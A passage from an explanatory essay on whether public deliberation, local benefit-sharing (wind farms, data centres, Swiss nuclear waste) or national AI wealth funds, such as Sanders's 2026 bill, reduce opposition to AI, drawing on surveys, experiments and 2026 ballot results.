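British citizens' juries have been demanding too. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a group of 50 people, to discuss technologies such as facial recognition. The council asked for stronger laws and an independent body to oversee the technology. One juror quoted in *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) was happy to use biometrics to withdraw money from a bank but worried about the police using it to identify people in the street. Field Reid and colleagues also found that Britons who feel better informed about technology are less likely to see benefits in facial recognition or targeted advertising. This is a correlation, as are the similar findings of Tully and colleagues.

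If companies ignore these demands, the frustration effect that Folger found could increase backlash later. Someone who has spent a weekend deciding that glasses should record only on command has a clear standard for judging the product.

### Public input on the rules for chatbots

Companies have also asked the public to help write the rules their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. Roughly half of the ideas they agreed on matched the rules Anthropic had written itself. Researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests and did about as well at language and maths. The following year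 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for Claude 3.

OpenAI took part in a similar exercise that June. Survey answers from 1,000 Americans set the agenda for an online forum, according to a transcript published by PDIS, a digital innovation unit of Taiwan's government. OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to influence AI. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how one team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn points of public agreement into draft policy clauses. Experts and members of the public revised the draft before a final vote. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on its rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules in response.

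Later projects have had less visible results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, Cohere and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes used the organisation's international surveys to check their assumptions and decide what to test. A Meta representative told the news site Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to public input was "very real", although it was still working out how to use the results.

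Public input changed the rules slightly in these cases. Anthropic's exercise recorded what people wanted from a chatbot, but it provides no evidence that being asked made them like AI more.

### People who did not take part

Fewer than 3,500 people took part in the four forums of 2023 to 2025, too few to measurably change a national poll even if all of them had become enthusiasts. At 1,000 participants a year, including every American adult would take more than 250,000 years. The numbers are small locally too. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which covered Colorado's AI law in October 2025, had a Colorado sample of 52 people in a state of about six million.

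Technology could make deliberation much cheaper. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* considers an AI-assisted moderator, which would let many more small groups talk at once. But organisers would still have to persuade people to come. In 2023 about a third of the 4,082 Americans surveyed for Meta's forum said they were interested, and fewer than one in ten took part, although all belonged to a survey company's panel. An open online discussion is easier to join. Sitra's *Summary* describes how the Finnish innovation fund invited everyone to help write rules for AI in public services. But an open invitation has the same problem GM Nation? had, because the people who choose to join may not represent the public.

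Mini-publics could still reduce backlash if people who don't take part trust decisions more when ordinary citizens have helped to make them. Germann and colleagues tested this with 1,309 Irish adults. Each person said whether Ireland should introduce a universal basic income of €200 a week, and then read about an imaginary decision that went against their wishes. The researchers focused on people who didn't get the decision they wanted because those who do tend to think it fair however it was made.

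A third of the people read that no mini-public had been involved. Another third read that a mini-public had recommended what they wanted but had been overruled. The rest read that a mini-public had recommended the opposite of what they wanted and that the final decision had followed its advice. The researchers also varied whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Everyone then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result, both from 0 to 10.

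| Difference in the process | Change in fairness rating | Change in acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-public whose advice the final decision followed, compared with none | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Mini-public whose advice the final decision overruled, compared with none | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

A mini-public made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision they opposed, but only when the decision followed its advice. When the advice was overruled, it made little difference whether politicians or voters overruled it. A referendum increased acceptance about twice as much as a mini-public whose advice was followed, perhaps because everyone gets a vote. As in the workplace studies of procedural fairness, people rated the process higher without necessarily liking the result. The experiment did not measure whether people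 became more favourable to a basic income.

The effect came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. Deliberation might therefore reduce opposition to AI if that opposition is really directed at elites. But the scenario involved an elected parliament, and people might react differently to an advisory forum that a technology company pays for and can ignore.

Governments often reject the advice of real mini-publics. Germann and colleagues cite a French citizens' convention on climate, where the government rejected 53% of the recommendations and watered down or changed another 37%. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) found that ignoring a mini-public can leave the wider public less supportive than if there had never been one. In another experiment, with 1,308 people, even small biases in who sat on the mini-public substantially reduced the gain in legitimacy, and larger ones could wipe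 it out. Such biases are hard to avoid because few people accept an invitation, and many of those who do have degrees.

Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, is more optimistic, and concludes from projects in California, Kentucky and Colorado that Americans are willing to accept what deliberative bodies decide. But case studies can't show whether people would have accepted the same decisions from an elected council. People also have to know that a mini-public took place. About two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of their Citizens' Assembly, which debated abortion before the national referendum on it. A company's weekend forum on AI glasses is unlikely to become nearly as well known.

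## Does a share of the benefits reduce opposition to local projects?

People who live next to a wind farm or a data centre put up with noise, traffic or a changed view, while most of the benefits go to customers and shareholders elsewhere. Developers often offer them money, cheaper power or part ownership to win their support. Such an offer can reach everyone in a village, whereas a mini-public reaches only the few who attend. Most of the evidence comes from wind power, where companies and governments have made these offers for decades.

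### Wind farms with local owners

*Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?* (Warren and McFadyen, 2010) compares opinion in two neighbouring parts of south-west Scotland, using a questionnaire that 106 people answered in 2006. The small island of Gigha has the first community-owned wind farm in Britain to supply the national grid, which opened in 2004. On the nearby Kintyre peninsula, commercial developers owned the wind farms.

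People on Gigha were consistently more positive about wind power than people on Kintyre, but most people in both places liked the look of the turbines. One of the two researchers wrote in a local web forum post, *Study into local perceptions of windfarms to be published*, that the gap was smaller than expected and that delays had made the study much smaller than planned. If the 106 respondents were split evenly between the two places, a gap of 15 percentage points on any one question could easily be due to chance.

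The two places also differed before the turbines went up. Climate Answers' *Repowering Communities case study* (2010) reports that Gigha's population fell from about 700 at its peak to 110 in 2001. The following year the islanders bought the island from its laird with £4 million in grants and loans. People who had stayed through the decline and then joined a buyout probably had more reason than most to welcome a new source of income. As owners, the islanders also ran the wind farm project themselves, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the income from the effect of making the decisions.

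Many Scots liked wind farms they did not own. In early 2003, before the Gigha turbines existed, the polling company MORI interviewed 1,810 adults living within 20 km of a wind farm. Ipsos' *Scots Support Increase In Windfarms* reports that 54% would have supported increasing the number of turbines at their local site by half.

Musall and Kuik (2011), in *Local acceptance of renewable energy*, found a similar gap in Germany. Large wind projects cost more than most communities can afford, so they tested whether owning part of one was enough. They interviewed residents of two small towns in Saxony. The community co-owned the turbines in Zschadraß, while a private company owned those at Nossen. Residents of Zschadraß were consistently more positive about renewable energy and more willing to accept it locally. But with only two towns, the gap could reflect other differences between them, such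 as a popular mayor who supported wind power, however many residents were interviewed.

An experiment can vary the offer while keeping everything else the same. In *Can't buy me acceptance?*, 811 Germans chose between hypothetical wind projects near their homes that offered different combinations of cheaper electricity, payments to the municipality and payments for social purposes. All three benefits made people more willing to accept a project, including the large group with no strong views about local wind farms, but the benefits did not win over the small group of opponents.

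Committed opponents matter for backlash because they are the people most likely to organise a petition or go to court. A payment could raise average support in a town by ten points without shrinking the protest group. It might still leave the group with fewer allies, which would help a developer more in a referendum than in a lawsuit.

### Payments that residents resented

A 2008 Danish law required developers to offer local residents at least 20% of the shares in a new wind project, with priority for those living closest. Neighbours could also claim compensation if turbines reduced the value of their homes. The government hoped to reverse growing opposition to wind farms by sharing the benefits and burdens more fairly.

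Leer Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen (2020), in *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines*, interviewed people near three of these projects and found that the schemes had not persuaded them that the distribution was fair. Residents complained that the benefits were too small, that not everyone had equal access to them and that the procedures were unfair. Some saw the payments as bribery. Residents had to buy the shares, so people without savings could end up living with the noise while richer people elsewhere in the village collected the dividends.

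We can't tell from three case studies how common these views were in Denmark. The researchers also had no similar project to compare these with, so opposition might have been even stronger without the schemes. But the interviews are evidence against the idea that any financial share will make people feel fairly treated. In 2020 Denmark replaced the share offer with an annual payment to close neighbours, so they no longer needed savings to benefit.

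Danes suspected bribery even though the law required the payments. Who receives the money may matter more. The University of Oslo's *Why some municipalities accept windpower farms* describes a study of Norwegian municipalities that had agreed to host turbines. They regarded damage to the landscape as "tolerable" if the compensation was right, and income from property tax was decisive. They were also generally satisfied with their role in the process, although several were disappointed later. However, the study covered only municipalities that had accepted turbines, and councils that receive the tax may be more satisfied than residents who can hear the turbines from home.

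Communities also resent getting nothing from local projects. Lindvall (2023) studied why Swedish municipalities reject wind power, found that a lack of local economic benefits contributed to opposition, and called for formal compensation for both municipalities and local communities. Kintyre community councils asked the Scottish Government to halt new renewable energy projects until it had held a public inquiry. They complained that some developers were refusing to pay community benefits or breaking agreements to pay them. They also feared that the number and height of new turbines would scar the landscape. More money could settle the dispute over payments, but it would not address the concern about the landscape.

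Breakey, Bossi and colleagues (2025) examine the charge that benefit-sharing schemes are bribes and note that the schemes have several moral justifications, including compensation and fair distribution. In practice, a justified payment can be harder to tell from a bribe. If a developer offers £100,000 for a new playground a week before the council votes, one resident may see it as fair payment for years of noise and another as an attempt to buy the vote.

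### Fair planning and turbine neighbours in the United States

Ben Hoen of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led a much larger survey, published in 2019 as *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors*. It covered 1,705 people living within five miles of a turbine. Attitudes were mostly positive or neutral. Only 8% of people within five miles had a negative view, compared with about a quarter of those within half a mile.

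People in the survey who thought the planning process had been fair tended to have a better opinion of their local wind project. In a separate analysis of the same survey, Jeremy Firestone and colleagues found that people were more likely to call the process fair if they thought the developer had been open, the community had been able to influence the outcome and they had had a say themselves. The developer's openness had the largest effect.

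People gave these answers after the turbines were running, so how they felt about the result may have affected their memories of the planning. Someone kept awake by the noise is likely to remember the developer as less honest than a neighbour who hears nothing would. The experiments on procedural fairness avoided this problem because the experimenters decided which students got a say. Still, the American findings fit the Danish complaints, and residents who distrust the planning process may also distrust the money that comes from it.

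### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

Offering money can reduce support. In 1993 Switzerland was considering the village of Wolfenschiessen as a site for storing low- and medium-level nuclear waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the facility, and 50.8% said yes. The researchers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident. Support fell to 24.6%.

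Offers varied by resident, from about $2,200 to about $6,500 per person per year, but their size made no difference to the share who accepted. When the researchers raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind. A second survey, of 206 other residents, found a smaller fall in support, from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post on the research.

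*The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) explained the fall as "motivation crowding-out". Many residents were willing to take the waste because the country had to put it somewhere and they felt a duty to help. Offering money turned the request into a commercial deal, so accepting no longer felt like a good deed. The money had to make up for the lost sense of duty as well as the risk, and for many people it was not enough.

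A simpler explanation is that residents took the payment as a sign of danger. A resident who thought the store was harmless might wonder why parliament would pay $6,500 a year to somebody who was at no risk. But when the researchers asked residents directly, few said they saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk. That is some evidence against this explanation, though people are not always aware of what made them suspicious.

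The two explanations imply different remedies. If people take payment as a sign of danger, independent safety checks should restore support. If payment crowds out civic duty, those checks would do little, but a benefit for the whole village might offend people less than a cheque. Neither explanation easily accounts for why support did not vary with the size of the offer. If payment had displaced civic duty, $6,500 should still have persuaded more people than $2,200. If a larger payment suggested a larger danger, the extra fear might roughly cancel out the appeal of the extra money, but such a close match would be a coincidence. Some people may have refused to let any sum change their answer.

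The survey was hypothetical. In the real vote, in 1994, a village meeting approved the store after the developer had offered to compensate the community, contrary to what the survey suggested. Voters in the wider canton blocked it the following year. The evidence on crowding-out in other settings is also mixed. Fines have made parents later to collect their children from kindergarten, but lotteries and other rewards have increased blood donations.

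Crowding-out is probably less of a risk for an AI data centre than it was in Wolfenschiessen, where there was more goodwill to lose because half the residents would have accepted the waste without payment. Few people feel a duty to host a building for a profitable technology company, although the industry's warnings about losing the AI race to China may be an attempt to create that sense of duty. A generous offer could still look like a bribe or make people suspect a problem with the building.

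### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI companies need, have become the most common reason for Americans to vote on anything to do with AI. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on them. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters chose to restrict or oppose data centres in 40 of the 41 contests tracked by the election website Ballotpedia. They approved five complete bans in California, Florida and Ohio, twelve partial bans in Kansas, Maine and Ohio, and three six-month pauses in Maine. Other measures set zoning rules or required a public vote on projects above a certain size.

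The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people where Applied Digital was already building a data centre. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, reports that the mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo signed confidentiality agreements with the company in July 2025. Residents learned of the project in August, and the city council approved it in September. Michael Swartz, a software developer in Harwood, helped found a group that put a new planning rule on the ballot. His wife, Amanda Swartz, told Rogelberg that "people deserve a say in projects of this scope." Applied Digital says it holds far more public meetings than the law requires.

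Harwood's voters rejected the rule by 325 votes to 105. It would have required large future developments of any kind to have an independent review and at least one public hearing, which the mayor argued would cost too much for such a small city. The rule would not have affected the existing project, although several headlines called the result a vote in favour of data centres. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) adds that the local chamber of commerce and some residents paid for leaflets against the rule, and that Swartz thought the official summary made the rule sound more burdensome than it was.

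The result provides little evidence that jobs and tax revenue had won Harwood over. It also counts against the view that the public is desperate for a say, since the town voted against giving itself more of one. But voters may have objected to the paperwork rather than to having more say, and city officials had given no meaningful response when the campaigners sought comments on a draft.

Opposition has also reached state governments. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for large new data centres for up to a year while regulators wrote standards for them. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* says the pause is meant to protect residents and the environment. Hochul said data centres threatened to raise electricity bills and use up natural resources. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, said local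 governments should be free to make deals with companies that promised enough economic benefits.

Maine had nearly adopted a statewide pause earlier in the year. According to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town struggling after its mill closed. In November, voters elsewhere in Maine approved their own pauses and partial bans. Jobs and taxes may well count for more in a town that has just lost its main employer, as the material-loss theory of resistance predicts. But the veto is evidence of what the governor thought the town needed, and its residents may have disagreed among themselves.

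### What companies offered

Companies had begun making offers well before the vote. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that would cover the full cost of supplying its data centres, not to ask towns to reduce its property taxes, and to fund local training and charities. Opposition to new local data centres nevertheless rose between the spring and summer Annenberg surveys. The promises might still have slowed the rise, and most respondents had probably never heard of them.

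Two days after the November vote, OpenAI introduced a "National Community Compact" in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. It committed to protecting local resources and creating jobs, and said that host communities should have a clear say. The company also began calling its data centres "compute campuses". *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the brand strategist Allen Adamson as saying that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse". The new name gives residents no stake in the building, and the vote came too early to test the rest of OpenAI's offer.

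In these packages, a promise to keep electricity bills from rising protects people from a loss but doesn't give them a share of the gains. A fixed donation to a school is a benefit, but it stays the same if the data centre's profits double. Property tax comes closer to a share of the gains, because a larger site usually pays more. None of these gives residents ownership of the project and the power to run it, as the people of Gigha had.

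Governments have often given public money to the companies that build data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports an estimate that the cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching $3.3 billion. A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed that the politicians closing schools for lack of money were also giving billions to data centres. Ending the exemption would answer that complaint more directly than a donation from a data centre company.

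### What opponents objected to

Almost every account of the vote mentions electricity bills. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses pollution and describes years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers. In Harwood, residents worried about noise, water, air quality, traffic and the loss of the town's character. Money could address some of these objections much better than others.

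| Objection | What a company could offer | What the offer would leave unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher electricity bills | To pay for the power stations and lines it needs | Residents have to trust that regulators have divided the costs correctly |
| Tax breaks | To pay the normal rate | Very little |
| Noise near homes or a school | Quieter cooling equipment, or a site further away | A payment alone would leave the noise as it was |
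| Water use | Cooling that reuses water, or money for new supplies | In a dry area there may be no spare water to buy |
| Pollution from generators | Cleaner power | Cash would not reduce the risk to health |
| Loss of a town's character | A smaller building, or none | Nearly everything |
| Secrecy and lack of a say | Early disclosure and a binding local vote | The town may vote no |

Electricity bills are also a problem because some of the people who pay them live far from the project. A utility that builds new power lines for a data centre may spread the cost over customers in several counties, while only one county collects the property tax. A deal that pleases the host town could therefore make customers elsewhere angrier. Within the town, a tax cut helps all homeowners equally, however close they live to the data centre. To match benefits to burdens, an offer would have to pay the nearest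 households more and protect distant customers from higher bills. The more closely a company matches the two, the more its payments to the nearest households may look like an admission of harm.

Some people also oppose data centres because they oppose AI. A discount on electricity would not address the concern of someone who expects AI to take their children's jobs. This kind of objection could explain why people vote for complete bans even where a company might offer good terms, but the ballots did not record voters' reasons.

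### Comparing places with and without offers

Nobody seems to have compared similar towns that were and were not offered a share of a data centre's benefits. Simply comparing approval rates would probably be misleading, because companies are likely to offer the most where they expect the most opposition. Companies could avoid this problem by choosing at random which of several planned sites get an ownership scheme first. Pollsters could copy the German wind experiment more cheaply by varying an imaginary data centre's effects on bills, taxes and noise, though the Swiss case suggests that people may vote differently when the project is real.

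Loudoun County in Virginia is the best-known example of a place that has gained a great deal from data centres. It has the world's largest cluster of them, and they provide more than a third of the county's general revenue, which has helped it to cut the property tax rate. Residents still complained about noise, power lines and buildings close to their homes. In March 2025 the county's supervisors ended a rule that had let companies build data centres in some areas without a public hearing. Loudoun has far more data centres than other counties and far more revenue from them, so the money may have reduced opposition for years before the number of buildings outweighed its effect.

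## Would a share in the profits of AI change public opinion?

A data centre's payments go mainly to the places around it, but a national fund that owned part of the AI industry could pay everyone in the country. Politicians and companies proposed several such funds in 2026. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports the argument for President Donald Trump's version, which is that Americans will like AI better if they can benefit from its success.

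### Who would own what

Supporters of the idea disagree about how much of the industry the public should own, and about whether companies should have any choice.

| Proposal | Source of the stock or money | Owner | Recipients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bernie Sanders's bill (2026) | A one-time tax of 50% of the stock of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million | A federal fund run by a seven-member commission | Everyone in America, through payments and public programmes |
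| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (2026) | Left open | A public fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI | Every citizen, possibly in cash |
| Sam Altman's American Equity Fund (2021) | A yearly tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value, paid in shares | A public fund | Every adult, in cash and shares |
| Windfall clause (2020) | AI companies' advance promise to give away part of any enormous profits | The companies' existing shareholders | People around the world |

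Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, says that large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public would own half of the AI business. Commissioners would vote the fund's shares and could block company decisions they thought harmful to the public. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill therefore offers the public a voice as well as a share of the gains, although individuals could influence the commission only by voting for the politicians who choose it. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled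 by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

Trump's version would be voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that companies would donate shares to start the fund that OpenAI had proposed in April. Some industry sources put the donation at between 1% and 5%. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to Fortune, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own part of AI companies but could not support a 50% stake. Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against any government stake.

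Altman suggested a more generous plan in 2021, with a yearly tax of 2.5%. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels contrasts this with OpenAI's newer document, which does not say how to finance the fund. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the windfall clause in 2020. One threshold they discussed was a yearly profit above 1% of the world's economic output, which would now be more than a trillion dollars. No company has ever earned close to that much, so a company that made the promise today would not yet have to pay anyone.

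Other plans would share money but not ownership. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Bores, the New York legislator who founded Who Decides, proposed an "AI dividend" that would work as insurance for people who lose their jobs.

### What a fund could pay

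The yearly payment per adult is the fund's value times the share it pays out each year, divided by the number of adults. Sanders's office values half of the AI companies at $7 trillion, which implies $14 trillion for the whole industry. The table assumes that this value holds, that there are 270 million American adults, and that the fund splits all its payouts equally among them.

| Public share of the companies | Value of the fund | Payment per adult if the fund pays out 5% | Payment per adult if it pays out 1% |
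| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $7 trillion | $1,296 | $259 |
| 5% | $700 billion | $130 | $26 |
| 1% | $140 billion | $26 | $5 |

Sanders promised a little over $1,000 rather than $1,296 because his plan includes children. That payment would use up the entire 5%. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* that the same fund is also supposed to support health care, education and housing, so any money spent on those services would reduce the payments.

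A payout of 5% is also optimistic. The bill forbids the fund to sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit. Large American companies as a group pay out between 1% and 2% of their market value in dividends each year. The commission could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on research and data centres.

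Suppose a worker earning $60,000 a year loses their job to AI and takes six months to find another. Leaving aside unemployment benefit, they lose $30,000, which is about 23 years of payments at $1,296 a year. If the new job pays 10% less than the old one, they also lose $6,000 a year, more than four times the annual payment.

But most people will not lose their jobs in any given year. If losing a job costs $30,000, a payment of $1,296 covers the average loss for anyone whose yearly risk has risen by less than about 4.3 percentage points (1,296 / 30,000). By that measure, the payment would leave most workers better off even if AI eliminated jobs quite quickly. It would do very little for those who lost their jobs, and they would have the most reason to protest. Paying every adult the full $60,000 salary would take a fund of $324 trillion at a 5% payout, far more than all the world's listed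 companies are worth.

The same money would provide much larger payments if the fund paid only people who lost their jobs. With five million recipients, $350 billion would give each one $70,000. Bores's plan follows this logic, as did the fund that helped West Coast dockworkers retire early. Its weakness as a way to win over the public is that people with secure jobs would get nothing, and most people who think AI is bad for society aren't worried about their own jobs.

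### What the polls asked

The most widely reported poll on Sanders's plan is Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which covered 1,690 American adults. Verasight told them that a senator had proposed a law to make AI companies hand over half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", and asked if they supported it. A random half of the respondents were told that the senator was Sanders. Support was 64% in that group and 69% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The question did not mention any payment, and respondents could not answer "don't know". Some of the support may therefore come from people who had never thought about the idea and saw no harm in it.

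Many people support the fund without thinking well of AI. In the same survey, 41% agreed that AI was having a positive impact on society. Even if all of them supported the fund, at least 28% of adults, or about four in ten of the fund's supporters, did not agree. Many people may like the plan because it takes half of the stock away from companies they distrust. Other limits on the companies were even more popular. For example, 81% wanted the federal government to have the power to block the release of a dangerous AI system.

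Other polls suggest that people want to share in the gains but disagree about how. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that majorities of Democrats (75%), Republicans (62%) and independents (57%) favoured a direct financial benefit for everyone. Most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership, retraining and safety research.

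Ownership looks less popular when compared with plans to protect jobs. CSAIP, which develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, surveyed Americans on 79 economic policies for *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). It measured support after respondents had read a short argument for and against each policy. Policies on jobs and training had significantly more support than those on ownership or taxes. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, former White House economic adviser Bharat Ramamurti reports a similar preference in a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where machines did almost all paid work. The most popular answer was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. But respondents preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income, because they thought work gave people dignity and purpose.

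People also worry about who would run a fund. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 internet users in 64 countries, most of them under 35. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its help, 67% chose direct cash payments to people. The researchers suspect that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them. Corruption was the most common worry about a fund, and 56% distrusted their own government.

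None of these polls measured whether a fund would make people like AI more. A pollster could begin to test this by telling a random half of respondents that a fund will pay them $1,000 a year, then asking everyone what they think of AI, but this would only measure reactions to a promise. The best evidence on real ownership comes from experiments on other topics.

### Israelis who received shares

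Before Israel's election in March 2015, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave shares to randomly chosen voters to test whether owning them made people more willing to compromise with the Palestinians (*Valuing Peace*, 2019). Conflict is bad for business, so shareholders might come to see a peace deal as in their interest.

The researchers gave about three-quarters of the 1,345 participants Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth roughly $50 or $100. The rest, the control group, received none. Asset holders had a financial incentive to trade each week, for up to seven weeks. The researchers sent them no political messages.

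Those who received assets were about four to six percentage points more likely to vote for left-wing parties, which were more supportive of the peace process. They were also less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. The change in attitudes still appeared in a follow-up survey about a year later. Because Jha and Shayo assigned the assets at random, a selection effect can't easily explain the result.

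Following the market seems to have taught the participants something about the cost of conflict. They were not simply voting to protect their money, since one vote could hardly change the value of a $100 portfolio, and the researchers ruled out a direct financial motive. If what they learned influenced their votes, people might need to pay attention to a share in AI companies for it to change their opinions. The Israelis had to make decisions about their shares every week, but a citizen whose shares sat in a federal fund could forget about them for most of the year.

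The effect of owning shares would also depend on what people learned from following them. An Israeli who followed share prices could see that violence hurt almost everyone financially. An American who followed AI shares might see that medical discoveries raise their price, but also that a company's shares can jump when it announces layoffs. This might make some owners more hostile to AI.

A related experiment in England gives more reason to expect a favourable change. Yotam Margalit and Shayo gave people money to invest over six weeks and randomly varied what they could do with it. Those who invested in shares moved to the right on questions about equality and personal responsibility, apparently because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less. People who owned AI shares might similarly come to distrust the industry less.

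An effect as large as the Israeli one would still leave more Americans expecting AI to be bad for society than good. In February, 40% expected it to be bad and 16% expected it to be good. If owning shares moved 5% of Americans from the first group to the second, 35% would expect it to be bad and 21% would expect it to be good.

### Carbon rebates that people hardly noticed

Carbon taxes offer a test on a national scale. They make fuel more expensive to reduce emissions, and some governments return the money to residents in equal payments to make the tax more popular. In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), Matto Mildenberger and colleagues studied the two countries that had such rebates, Canada and Switzerland. They surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the start of the national scheme in 2019, and ran a large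 survey of Swiss residents.

Many recipients in both countries did not know about the rebate or underestimated how much they got. This may be partly because Swiss residents received theirs as a discount on their health insurance bill, and Canadians at first claimed theirs on their tax returns. Support for carbon pricing barely changed after the Canadian payments began, and people's beliefs about the rebate depended more on their party than on what they had received.

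The researchers tested whether better publicity would help by telling a random group of respondents how much they really received. This raised support modestly in Switzerland, but in Canada it may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. Some of them may have compared the true amount with what they believed the tax cost them and concluded that they were losing money.

By 2024 a family of four in Ontario was receiving C$1,120 a year in carbon rebates, paid quarterly. Canada's parliamentary budget officer estimated that most households got back more than they paid in the charge itself. The Conservatives nevertheless made "axe the tax" their slogan, and in 2025 the Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer charge from April 1, and the rebates with it. Millions of people had a financial reason to defend the policy, but too few defended it to keep it in place.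 High inflation made any charge on fuel harder to defend, so the rebates might have won more support when prices were rising more slowly.

An AI dividend would have one advantage over these rebates, because a tax on AI companies' stock would take nothing directly from most households, whereas drivers paid the carbon charge every time they filled the tank. But some people already blame AI for higher monthly electricity bills. Anyone who compared the bill with the dividend might react as the Canadian Conservatives did, whether or not they came out ahead. And if Americans judged the dividend by the party that introduced it, the money would do little to persuade the other party's supporters.

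### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska shows that a payment can become very popular. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. In recent years it has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000. It arrives under its own name and most people get it at about the same time, so it is much harder to overlook than a discount on an insurance bill.

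Alaskans strongly defend their dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund. In 1999 the state government asked voters if it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and about 83% said no. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by roughly half to help close a budget deficit. He became deeply unpopular and dropped out of the 2018 governor's race, which Mike Dunleavy won after promising much larger dividends.

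It is less clear whether the dividend created support for oil. Alaskans have often voted in the industry's favor. In 2020 they rejected higher taxes on the largest oil fields by 58% to 42%. But oil also provides many of the state's best-paid jobs and much of its budget, and Alaskans pay no state income tax. In the 2020 campaign, the oil companies far outspent their opponents. These other influences make it impossible to isolate the dividend's effect on the votes.

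The design of Alaska's oil fund gives residents only a weak reason to want more drilling. The fund invests oil royalties in shares, property and other assets around the world, and pays the dividend from the earnings. If Alaska stopped producing oil, the fund would receive no new royalties but could still pay dividends. An Alaskan can therefore defend the dividend while opposing a new oil field.

OpenAI's fund would resemble Alaska's in this respect, because it would invest in a wide range of companies and might still pay well if governments restricted AI. Sanders's fund would hold only AI stock and could not sell it, so its payments would depend on the profits of the companies that the commission was supposed to restrain. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but his fund would give people a stronger financial reason than OpenAI's to oppose a slowdown. Schena (2026), who studies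 sovereign wealth funds, expects a government fund of this kind to involve many hard choices. An obvious one would arise if the commission wanted to stop a profitable product that threatened jobs, because stopping it would cut everyone's dividend.

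## What happened between mathematicians and AI companies in 2026?

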